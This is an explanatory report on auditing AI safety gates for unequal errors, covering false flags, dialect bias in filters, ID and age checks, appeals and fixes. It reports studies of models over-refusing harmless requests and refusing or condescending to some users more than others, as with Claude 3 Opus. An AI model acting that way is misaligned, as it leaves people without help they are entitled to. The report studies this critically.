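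OpenAI can also send a request to a fallback model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, reported in April that after repeated flags OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2, the fallback model at the time. OpenAI's current help page confirms that its safety systems may block, slow or reroute individual requests, even for approved security workers.

Many bias tests would miss most of this. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that tests which score the content of a model's answers filter out refusals first and can't detect delays or rerouting. They would count a user who waited a minute for a weaker model's answer as having received an answer. An auditor needs a log of what happened to each request, including which model replied and how long the reply took.

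### How a small error rate grows

A *false flag* is a flag on a legitimate request. Suppose a company restricts any account that collects five flags in a month. (OpenAI doesn't disclose its thresholds.) The table shows what happens to users who send only legitimate requests, if the errors are independent:

| Requests in a month | False flag rate per request | Users with at least one flag | Users with five or more |
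|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Suppose a company restricts an account after five flags, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of native speakers' requests and 0.3% of second-language writers' requests. Among people who send 1,000 requests, second-language writers are then about 50 times as likely to be wrongly restricted. The gap of 0.2 percentage points in false flag rates, which the company might dismiss, produces a gap of about 18 points in restricted accounts. Heavy use also raises the risk, so someone who relies on the model all day is much more likely to be restricted than an occasional user with the same error rate.

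Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because people repeat the same kinds of work. An average false flag rate of 0.1% could mean that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the requests from 2% of users and never wrongly flags anyone else's. If everybody sends 1,000 requests, the affected users would average 50 false flags each, and nearly all of them would lose normal access.

The restriction can also become hard to escape. OpenAI said in June that new risky activity could extend the period of extra checks. Suppose the period ends only after a week without a flag. A user who averages one false flag a month has about a 79% chance of going a given week without one, while a user who averages one every two days has about a 3% chance and would be restricted almost all the time.

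Counting flags for a whole organization also harms people the classifier never flagged. If 100 employees each average 0.05 false flags a month, the chance that any particular employee reaches five flags in a given month is about three in a billion, but the chance that the group reaches five is 56%. A small company that never set up separate user identifiers could lose access this way.

### Who gets flagged and who can get trusted access

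Ordinary developers are worth checking as well as professional security workers, because they may trigger the same safeguards. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer described getting a warning during what they called completely normal software development, and noted that developers routinely build login systems, backups and administrative tools. One complaint doesn't establish a rate, and OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards give no false flag rate for any group. Other groups worth testing include students on security courses, volunteers who maintain open-source software and people trying to recover their own locked accounts.

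OpenAI lets some users qualify in advance for looser safeguards through Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of OpenAI Daybreak. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers for tasks such as analyzing malware and checking patches. It may ask applicants about their organization and cybersecurity capabilities. The access it grants depends partly on whether the applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favor an established company over a volunteer.

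Individuals also have to meet several practical requirements:

| Requirement | Legitimate users who might not meet it |
|---|---|
| Paid plan | Students and unpaid volunteers |
| Identity verification, including a government ID | People without an accepted ID |
| Age 18 or over | Teenagers who look for security flaws legally |
| Physical security key | People who can't buy, afford or easily handle one |
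| Supported region | Everyone who lives elsewhere |

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries and harder to use for people with limited dexterity or vision. OpenAI offers a bundle of keys to eligible users in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area, but people can use other compatible keys.

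Organizations apply through a separate process, so employees of a large company may avoid these individual hurdles. Suppose that, without approval, 20% of both company employees and independent workers would lose normal access because of false flags, and that approval prevents three quarters of those losses among the people who have it. If 80% of the employees get approval and only 20% of the independents do, 8% of the employees lose normal access, compared with 17% of the independents.

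Approval can fail too. OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of a technical fault in its own verification process, then invited them to reapply without guaranteeing that they would get it back. An audit should count people who lost trusted access this way, as well as those who never qualified. (Appeals against the restrictions themselves raise many of the same problems as appeals against an age check.)

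### Image filters and five English dialects

Public evidence about language comes mainly from content filters, which are easier for outsiders to test than OpenAI's account safeguards. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, examined filters that screen the text prompts people give to image generators. They started with 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones in standard American English, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five other dialects. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that three filters flagged:

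| Dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI's moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| African American Vernacular English | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.09% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.25% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.17% |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, was nearly three times as likely to flag a harmless prompt in Chicano English as in standard English. But it flagged fewer prompts in Jamaican English, while LatentGuard flagged more. The groups affected vary by product, as they do in face age estimation.

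Kim and colleagues also checked whether NSFW-T was just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the typos shifted a language model's numerical representation of each prompt about as far as the dialect version did. NSFW-T's flag rate on harmless prompts changed by less than half a percentage point, so the filter was evidently responding to features of the dialects themselves, such as particular words or grammar.

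OpenAI's moderation API caught only about 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English, and even fewer in most of the other dialects. It looks fair if an auditor checks only false flags, but its false flag rate is low partly because it flagged so little.

Some safeguards restrict users without telling them, so users have no refusal to appeal. PromptGuard, which tries to make an image safer by altering how the generator interprets the prompt, often produced images that matched harmless requests less well. By the researchers' measure, this happened with 20% of prompts in standard English and 40% to 50% of prompts in the other dialects. The measure is crude because a change in style or layout can also lower the match.

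The main weakness of the study is that no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Translating the prompts back into standard English suggested that they had kept their meaning, but did not show whether anyone would write that way. The results are good evidence that these filters react to dialect features, but weaker evidence of how often they would misclassify what real speakers write.

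### Errors in both directions

A filter can restrict a group's harmless speech while failing to protect the same group from abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both failures occur because filters classify a message by its wording instead of by what it does. Someone who quotes an insult to condemn it uses the same words as the person who made it, and a polite message can be hateful without containing any word that a filter detects.

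Their examples include an older test of four hate-speech detectors, two of them commercial moderation services. All four misclassified most harmless uses of slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed, and the commercial services did worst. But the detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data included plenty of it.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a list of offensive words to recent moderation models, in 11 languages. They used hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements that resembled hate speech. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling the two kinds of statement apart. The harmless statements were deliberately difficult, so the false flag rates, often above 40%, don't apply to ordinary conversation. The three moderation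 models were also built to screen requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech.

The word list flagged none of the Hindi statements, harmless or hateful, because the list used Hindi script and the test used Latin letters. Its lack of false positives is therefore not evidence that it treats Hindi speakers well.

On average, the larger moderation models were much better than a small one at separating hateful from harmless statements in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi. A company that upgraded its filter because the new one had a higher average score could therefore widen the gap between language groups.

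Sabadin and colleagues also report that the model PolyGuard over-restricted and under-protected Arabic speakers more than speakers of most other languages. The evidence for over-restriction is weak. PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic statements, the highest rate of any language, but its rates for the best- and worst-treated languages differed by 12.3 percentage points. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6 points, partly because many of the statements came from the same templates. The gap between languages in missed hate speech was larger than chance would explain.

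The same problem affects any ranking of languages. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages in each of 10 languages, and an auditor tests 100 messages per language, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points on average. The auditor can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by shuffling the results among the languages many times, keeping results from the same template together. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells harm-detection software, which gives them an interest in promoting their approach, but this check is useful regardless.

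A group can also be falsely restricted more often because of what its members write about. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people, and an earlier Llama model refused a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. The study measured refusals by the group a prompt mentioned, not the group its writer belonged to. But if Jewish users ask about Jewish life more often than others do, they will get more of these refusals.

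Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no relation to how often it complied with harmful ones. Companies therefore can't assume that more false restrictions provide more protection.

### When refusals depend on who the user seems to be

A model can act as the gate itself, without a separate classifier, if it decides whether to answer partly on what it believes about the user. The best-known evidence is now mainly of historical interest. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The table shows how often three models refused to answer:

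| Model | No biography | Less-educated, non-native English speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude 3 Opus refused these users more often, though MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Study*, a summary of the research, says "the models" did. But accuracy fell for all three models on at least one question set. When Claude refused less-educated users, it used condescending or mocking language 44% of the time, and it sometimes withheld answers on subjects such as anatomy that it gave correctly to others.

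Poole-Dayan presented the paper at a conference in January 2026, which may make the results sound current, but all three models are several generations old. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on today's leading models. The closest newer studies change something important:

- Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open-weight models to adopt a persona, such as a Black or Muslim person, while rating text. In the task with the most refusals, the rate fell from 87% for one Llama 2 model to 0.1% for a Llama 3.2 model, but Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. The persona described the model, not the user.
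- Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models writing requests in more and less fluent English. Less fluent requests got worse answers. A one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the answer's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The study didn't measure refusals.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether a model reacts to a stated identity or to the way someone writes. They asked Gemma-3-12B to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others the user stated no identity but gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English.

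Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. It evaded the task 95 times when the instruction was in standard English with no stated identity, and 116 times when it was in African American Vernacular English, so that dialect gave no advantage over standard English. It evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be Black and an average of 424 times for the other two stated identities. Adding any personal description evidently caused most of the evasions, and claiming to be Black added more. This may explain much of the difference behind the researchers' conclusion that users do better by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

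Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. A second model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. An auditor should report explicit refusals separately from requests for clarification, since a user can often answer a request for clarification in one more message.

Differences in refusal rates between languages also vary by model. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu and none in English, but the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. A high refusal rate can also reflect a model's generally poor performance in a language. In *PowerBench* (2026), one model refused 86% of requests in Swahili and 8% in English, but its Swahili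 output was so poor that the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

### Establishing what the user wanted

An auditor can check a person's age against a document, but no document records why someone asked a question. A user may have several reasons or change their mind after reading the answer. The evidence that would establish the user's purpose, such as a client's permission to test its server, is often outside the conversation.

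Auditors can define a false flag strictly, as a flag on a request that would be harmless from anyone, or more broadly, to include any request whose sender had a legitimate purpose. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests from people who say they work in security. Experts judge 400 of the requests harmless from anyone, and the senders of another 350 can prove they had permission. The share of flags that were false is 40% under the strict definition and at least 75% under the broader one. Some of the other 250 requests may also have come from people doing legitimate work without paperwork, such as testing their own router. If independent workers have less paperwork than company employees, counting only documented purposes will understate the errors that affect them.

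Telling a model the purpose of a request doesn't reliably reduce wrongful refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on harmless requests that look unsafe, with and without an introduction saying the work was for a supreme court. For German requests about sexual content, the introduction raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 6% to 59%. Qwen 3 rarely refused with or without it. These models are much smaller than those behind the major chatbots, but an auditor could run the same test on any gate, since court staff have to deal with unpleasant subjects.

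Auditors don't need to judge intent when they test with requests that experts have labeled harmless, because the right decision is the same for every sender. *RefusalBench* (2026) used biology requests based on well-known proteins and published laboratory methods. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 58%, while 12 of the 19 models refused fewer than 7%. Such a set can expose an overly strict gate, but it can't measure errors on ambiguous requests, which much legitimate security work involves. To measure those errors, an auditor could collect requests from engineers whose employers confirm the work was authorized.

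Labelers need to understand how different groups write. Sabadin and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators became less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning that its author probably wrote in African American English. Labelers also shouldn't know whether the gate flagged a request, so that the gate's decision doesn't influence their labels.

Using AI models as reviewers doesn't remove the problem. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to label 150 items from existing safety tests. Both models agreed closely with the original labels and with each other. But they judged only the text, so their agreement isn't evidence of what a real sender intended.

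An auditor can compare groups by giving the same harmless tasks to engineers who are native speakers, who write in a second language, or who have dyslexia, and having each write the request in their own words. Any difference in how often the classifier flags them then comes from how they write rather than the jobs they do. The auditor also needs tasks from each group's real work, because an independent tester may handle riskier material than an engineer at a bank.

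Testing requests one at a time doesn't show how flags accumulate on an account. With the engineers' consent, the company could replay a month of their legitimate work, in order, through a test copy of its safeguards and count how many accounts in each group the safeguards would have restricted. Outsiders who tried this on live accounts could be suspended, so they should get the company's agreement first.

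## Auditing identity checks and appeals after a wrong restriction

An adult whom a classifier wrongly restricts may regain full access in minutes, in months or never, depending on *recourse*, the steps a company offers for undoing the mistake, such as a selfie check, an ID check or an appeal. Those steps also fail for some people, sometimes the same people the classifier tends to misjudge.

### How two modest gaps become a large one

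The share of a group's adults who stay restricted is

lasting restriction rate = false restriction rate × share of wrongly restricted adults for whom every remedy fails

Suppose a classifier wrongly restricts 2% of day workers and 4% of night workers. Of those wrongly restricted, 10% of the day workers and 40% of the night workers never regain full access. The lasting restriction rates are therefore 0.2% and 1.6%. Night workers are twice as likely to be wrongly restricted and, once restricted, four times as likely to stay that way, so their risk of lasting restriction is eight times as high. If one team runs the classifier and another handles support, both could report their own gaps accurately and still miss the eightfold gap in lasting restrictions.

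By the same formula, making recourse work as well for night workers as it does for day workers would cut their lasting rate to 0.4%, while halving their false restriction rate would cut it only to 0.8%.

An auditor has to measure how often a remedy works among wrongly restricted adults, because they differ from adults in general. A 19-year-old is more likely than a 50-year-old both to chat like a minor and to fail a selfie check. A remedy that works for 90% of a company's adult users might therefore work for only 60% of those who need it.

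Getting a wrong restriction lifted usually takes several steps. A user may have to notice an email, understand it, find a suitable device, take a usable photograph and pass the check. If 90% of the people in one group and 80% in another complete each of these five steps, 59% of the first group and 33% of the second get the restriction lifted. A gap of 10 percentage points at each step becomes a gap of 26 points overall.

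### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Most details in the table come from the companies' help pages. *Anthropic Introduces Age Checks and ID Verification for Claude* (Elad, 2026) reported the three options that Claude users get from Yoti, an outside age-checking company.

| Restriction | Remedy | Account in the meantime | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's teen version | Live selfie, government ID or both, through Persona | Active, with teen protections | None |
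| ChatGPT's required age check in Italy | Selfie, ID or both through Persona, or a check through Stripe after the deadline | Active, then disabled | 60 days |
| Claude account paused over age | Selfie, scan of a passport or driver's license, or an over-18 credential from the Yoti app | Paused | 28 days, according to one user |
| Claude identity check | Physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie, through Persona | Not stated | Not stated |
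| Claude account banned | Appeal form | Banned, but the user may be able to export data | Not stated |

Not everyone in teen mode can use OpenAI's age check, which looks like the mildest remedy. OpenAI promises it to adults whom an updated prediction moved out of the adult version. Other users have to find out whether their account is eligible. Adults whom the system placed in teen mode from the start might not be, and a temporary fault in the mobile apps shows the "Verify age" option even on ineligible accounts. New users may therefore face a higher risk of error and be less certain of getting it corrected.

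OpenAI tells people who can't take a selfie to use a government ID instead. But it also says Persona checks that the user's selfie matches the photo on the ID. An auditor should test whether people who can't take a selfie can pass with an ID alone.

OpenAI limits how many times users can try to verify their age, but doesn't specify the limit. According to its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a message telling the user to contact support can mean that they have reached the limit. A failed check may leave teen protections in place.

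In Italy, OpenAI gives users 60 days to complete an age check, then disables their accounts until they do. They can regain access through Stripe, a payments company that also checks identities, but this doesn't change the age status that OpenAI uses for teen mode. An adult whom OpenAI has also misclassified as a teen must then pass a second check, with Persona, to leave teen mode. An auditor who counted the reopened account as a full recovery would miss the remaining restriction.

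OpenAI's estimates of the wait also vary. *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?* says it takes a few hours in most cases, while *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* says processing may take a few days and the confirmation email may not arrive promptly. Users who hear nothing may assume they failed.

Anthropic's identity check has stricter document rules than its separate age check. Anthropic requires a physical, undamaged and unexpired ID and rejects mobile driver's licenses, scans and temporary paper IDs. It tells users to have a phone with a camera ready, but in another version of the same help page it accepted a computer's camera. These requirements can change even if the classifier doesn't, so auditors should record the date of the instructions they tested.

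Anthropic warns that when the error comes from an app store, a parent or guardian may have set the age on an account in a family group, and the user may have to work with them to correct it. A 20-year-old estranged from their parents could find this harder than showing a passport.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* says banned users can appeal but must log in to reach the form, and it warns of slower responses than normal. Banned users can also log in to export their data, although Anthropic may limit what they get, depending on the violation. It isn't clear whether users whose accounts are paused over age can do the same. An auditor should test this, because a wrongly paused adult who can't export their data could lose months of work as well as the use of the account.

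### One user's route back into Claude

The AppleVis user whose Claude account Anthropic paused in May 2026 reported in November, about six and a half months later, that they had regained access. Their posts in *Help with age verification* are one person's account, but they describe the obstacles in unusual detail.

When the face check failed in May, the user had no ID to use instead. By November they had a state ID and had installed the Yoti app. Their screen reader could read the app, but they found positioning their face inaccessible. The app offered a video test that required saying three words shown on the screen, so they listened to the words through an earphone and repeated them. They still didn't get an age estimate and had to photograph the ID, which they also struggled to do.

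Claude's login page then displayed a code for the Yoti app to scan. A screenshot of the code didn't work, so they needed a second device. Their only other device was a school laptop, which they expected to block Claude, but it didn't. They had enough sight to find the code on its screen. A user with no sight might have got stuck at this last step, even with a valid ID stored in the app.

In May, the user understood that they had 28 days to verify, but the login page still offered an age check in November. If the deadline wasn't final, a user who believed it could have given up unnecessarily. It is unclear from the posts whether the old chats survived or whether Anthropic answered the appeal.

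They also don't prove that Anthropic was wrong. The user never gives their age and mentions a school with dormitory staff. Passing the check suggests the user was 18 by November, but they could have been 17 in May, in which case both the pause and the restoration were correct. A company that counts everyone who eventually passes a check as wrongly restricted will overstate its errors. It should compare the birth date on the ID with the date of the restriction.

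### Adults without an accepted ID

In a 2023 survey cited by Rescorla and colleagues, 9% of American adults had no valid driver's license. They were disproportionately non-white, poorer or aged 18 to 29. Some would have had a passport or state ID card, so the share with no accepted ID was presumably lower.

The survey figure also leaves out people who have a license but can't use it for the check. Someone who has just renewed a license may have only a temporary paper one, and a blind user may be unable to photograph a valid card clearly. An auditor needs to know how many wrongly restricted adults can produce a document the company accepts on the day they need it.

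That share will vary by country. Rescorla and colleagues expect nearly all adults to have an ID where a national identity card is compulsory. Whether immigrants can pass the check may depend on which foreign or temporary documents the company accepts. OpenAI's examples of accepted documents include residency permits and employment authorization cards, while Anthropic's are passports, driver's licenses, and state and national ID cards. On a related page, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI rules out any exceptions to the process.

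Some age-checking companies search commercial records linked to an email address, so users don't need a camera or an ID. But when one of them, VerifyMy, tested this on 102,460 addresses, it failed to confirm adulthood for at least 10% of adults in every age and sex group. The check might fail even more often for people with few records, such as recent immigrants.

### When several remedies fail the same people

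Rescorla and colleagues warn against multiplying the failure rates of two identity checks to estimate how many people would fail both, because the failures may be related. For instance, someone who covers their face for religious reasons may be unable to use either a selfie check or a photo ID. If 20% of adults fail a selfie check and 10% have no accepted ID, more than 2% could therefore be unable to pass either check.

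Age can link the failures too. Young adults are the hardest to tell from minors by their faces and also the most likely to lack ID. The table shows 1,000 imaginary adults whom a gate has wrongly restricted:

| | Aged 18–20 | Over 20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly restricted | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Fail the selfie check | 210 (70%) | 35 (5%) | 245 (24.5%) |
| Have no accepted ID | 60 (20%) | 35 (5%) | 95 (9.5%) |
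| Stuck because both remedies fail | 42 | 2 | 44 (4.4%) |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 2.3%, or 23 people, about half the true number. The two failures are unrelated within each age group, but the estimate is too low because the overall rates combine young adults, who often fail both checks, with older adults, who rarely fail either. All but two of the stuck people are 20 or younger.

From the two overall rates alone, the company could determine only that between 0 and 95 people are stuck with a wrong restriction. To find the true number, it has to follow each person through every remedy.

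Several remedies can also fail for the same reason. The AppleVis user could choose a selfie, an ID scan or an app credential, but all three required them to aim a camera. People with facial differences may get no estimate from a selfie, and Rescorla and colleagues note that software may then fail to match their faces to their IDs. For these users, a remedy that works without a camera could help more than another camera check with a lower error rate.

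Extra remedies also give minors more ways to get around a restriction. If 10% of restricted minors could pass the selfie check and 5% could pass the ID check with a parent's document, between 10% and 15% could regain access to full behavior, depending on how much the two groups overlap. An auditor should therefore measure the missed restriction rate again after users have used these remedies.

### What appeal statistics can reveal

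Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous half-year. These figures cover bans for every reason, not only age, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason or by group.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
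| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturned bans per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Overturned bans per 10,000 bans | 12 | 37 |

Bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. An appeal in 2026 was roughly three times as likely to succeed. This could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, that its reviewers became more lenient, or that it reversed one large batch of errors. The ratios are approximate because reviewers may decide a December appeal in January.

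The 42,000 overturned bans are close to a minimum for the number of wrongful bans in that half-year, provided the reviewers were right to overturn them. The maximum is hard to infer from them, again because of the selective labels problem. If unappealed bans were wrongful as often as appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably far too high, since many banned accounts may belong to spammers who never appeal. But legitimate users may also not appeal, because they missed the email, lost access to their login or expected to be ignored.

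Anthropic could narrow the range by having new reviewers examine a random sample of the roughly 11 million bans that nobody appealed. If they found 20 wrongful bans in a sample of 2,000, the estimate for all 11 million would be about 110,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 70,000 to 170,000. That would be well above the number of bans the company overturned. It should also sample rejected appeals, preferably without telling the new reviewers what the first reviewers decided.

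Success rates for appeals can also make recourse look fairest to the group it serves worst. Imagine that a company wrongly bans 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 second-language writers:

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeal | 400 | 100 |
| Regain the account | 200 | 60 |
| Success rate among those who appeal | 50% | 60% |
| Still banned | 800 (80%) | 940 (94%) |

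Second-language writers win a larger share of their appeals, perhaps because only those with the clearest cases try to write one in English. But far fewer of them get their accounts back.

### Attempts, abandonment, time and refusal

To see where recourse fails, a company needs to log what happens to every restricted user, including those who never open the check:

| What to log | Detail to keep | Mistake it prevents |
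|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The method used and the reason for each failure | Treating a pass on the sixth try as an easy success |
| Abandonment | The last step the user reached | Assuming that everyone who gave up was a minor |
| Time to restoration | The time from the restriction to full behavior, with unresolved cases included | Reporting the wait only for people who succeeded |
| Refusal to hand over data | The user's answer to an optional question about why they stopped | Confusing distrust with inability |

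The company should compare all four by group. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under European Commission guidelines, age checks should be accessible to all minors, whatever their disability, language, ethnic origin, gender, religion or minority status. An audit of wrongly restricted adults could start with the same list and add age and the type of ID people hold.

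Canceled checks need their own code in the log. OpenAI shows the message "Unfortunately, your age could not be verified. Please try again later" to some users who cancel partway through. If the company recorded those users as failures, it couldn't tell whether they had been unable to get the camera to work or had left when they saw the request for an ID.

Average waiting times can leave out people who never regain full AI behavior. Suppose 90 of 100 wrongly restricted sighted adults and 50 of 100 wrongly restricted blind adults regain it, and those who do typically wait one day in both groups. A company that published only the wait would report no difference. It should report the share of all wrongly restricted adults in each group who have regained full behavior after a day, a week and a month. Someone restricted last week shouldn't count in the one-month figure yet.

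People have understandable reasons to refuse identity checks. In 2025, hackers obtained data that Discord, a messaging service, had collected for age checks. TechRadar reported that many adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode minded the extra step less than being misread and having to give up more personal details. OpenAI's arrangement somewhat limits the exposure because Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate. But users have to trust both companies to keep to these limits.

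Users who refuse an ID check may lose access even when the company presents the check as a choice. Anthropic described its ID checks as a way for a "small subset of users" with flagged accounts to appeal and avoid losing access entirely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* pointed out that the policy doesn't explain what users lose if they decline. If refusing means losing the account, an audit should count a wrongly restricted adult who refuses as still restricted. Excluding these users would make the appeals process look more effective as more people refused the check out of distrust.

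More users could refuse an identity check than fail it for technical reasons. Adult sites that introduced age checks have reported that fewer than 10% of users completed them. Visitors to those sites have stronger reasons than most to stay anonymous and can easily go elsewhere, so we can't use this figure to estimate how many ChatGPT or Claude users would refuse. But a check's accuracy may matter little if most people never finish it.

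Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they record failed age checks by people who may be children. The company can store each person's steps under a random number, keep the answers about disability or language separately, and delete both after counting the results.

Outsiders can test recourse with far fewer people than they need to test the gate, because failed recoveries are much more common than false restrictions. By the sample-size formula used earlier, distinguishing a 10% recovery failure rate from a 40% rate takes only about 30 wrongly restricted adults per group. A disability organization could recruit 40 blind and 40 sighted adults, ask the company to restrict their accounts on purpose, and record what happens when each person tries to regain full access. The two groups should be similar in age and have similar IDs and devices. The volunteers should attempt the check without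 help from the organizers, since the AppleVis user had to get through most of it alone.

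## Reducing unequal errors and what each method costs

Better recourse lifts wrongful restrictions on adults sooner, but the classifier keeps making the same mistakes. To change those mistakes, a company can work on the training data, the training method or the rule it applies to the finished scores. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) gives the usual names for these stages: pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Better data mainly costs the company money, while changing the threshold costs it almost nothing but usually helps some users at the expense of others.

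### Better data for badly served groups

A classifier trained on few confirmed adults who work nights can't learn how they differ from teenagers. The company can recruit more of them, check their ages and add their accounts to the training data. The company doesn't need to know who works nights when the gate makes a decision, because the classifier learns the difference from signals it already uses.

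Kim and colleagues tried this with the language model behind NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter that often flagged harmless Chicano English. They trained new versions on the same number of prompts each time, but varied how many were in standard American English and how many in five other dialects:

| Share of training prompts in standard English | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Average gap in false flag rates between standard English and the other dialects |
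|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| 17% (equal shares of all six) | 100% | 99.95% | 0 points |

Replacing 1% of the standard English training prompts with dialect versions nearly closed the gap, and overall accuracy rose. A real gate is unlikely to be this easy to fix, because the harmful and harmless prompts in this test came from different collections, which probably made them easy to tell apart. The same AI model also wrote the dialect versions for both training and testing.

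If a company has only a few examples from a group, it can train the classifier on them more often. This *balanced sampling* reduced the average gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points when 99.5% of the prompts were in standard English. But repetition adds no new information, so repeating the accounts of 50 nurses doesn't teach the classifier anything about security guards.

Users lose little from better data, apart from the privacy that volunteers give up. But the labels have to be right. If the company relies on birth dates that minors have faked, a larger sample will contain more of the same errors.

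### Removing or correcting a misleading signal

Dropping a signal such as time of day can shrink a gap, but in the earlier invented test the classifier also wrongly restricted more of the other adults as a result. The classifier may also use another signal in place of the dropped one. Hardt and colleagues call such substitutes *redundant encodings*, and because of them, deleting a group label from the data doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

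The company first has to establish that the signal is misleading. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending cases in which scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same statistical relationship. In one, the lender's score relies partly on a stand-in for the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it relies on income, which directly predicts whether the applicant will repay. An auditor can't tell from error rates alone which case applies, and needs other evidence, such as the earlier tests that change one signal at a time.

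A company can train the classifier on examples that contradict a signal instead of removing the signal. Sarridis and colleagues added photographs of children with digitally drawn stubble or makeup to the training data, still labeled as underage. They left the large image models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of each. MiVOLO was the most vulnerable model. Under the alteration that caused the most errors, ordinary training let it identify 59% of children as underage when altered photographs made up 1% of the underage examples, and 81% when they made up 10%. A method called BPA, which sorts images into clusters and reweights them without needing group labels, reached 93% when altered photographs made up 1%.

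The test set contained only children, so these results don't show whether the correction made errors more common among adults. A model that classified everyone as under 13 would have scored 100%. A classifier trained to give stubble less weight may wrongly reject more young men with real beards. Sarridis and colleagues also didn't report whether the correction narrowed the gaps between girls and boys or between racial groups.

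### Training with fairness constraints

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so mistakes about a small group count for little. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) describes the usual alternative, which is to make the classifier as accurate as possible while limiting some difference between groups. A company can also add a penalty for the gap and minimize

average error + λ × gap in false restriction rates

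where λ sets the price of inequality. Suppose one version of the gate has an average error of 5% and a gap of nine percentage points, and another has an average error of 6% and a gap of two points. With λ at 0.1, training favors the first version, at 5.9% against 6.2%. With λ at 0.2, it favors the second, at 6.4% against 6.8%.

The company needs to know which group each person in its training data belongs to, but not the groups of the users it later judges. Training with this formula might close the gap either by reducing wrongful restrictions among night workers or by increasing them among everyone else, so the auditor should ask for each group's error rates before and after training.

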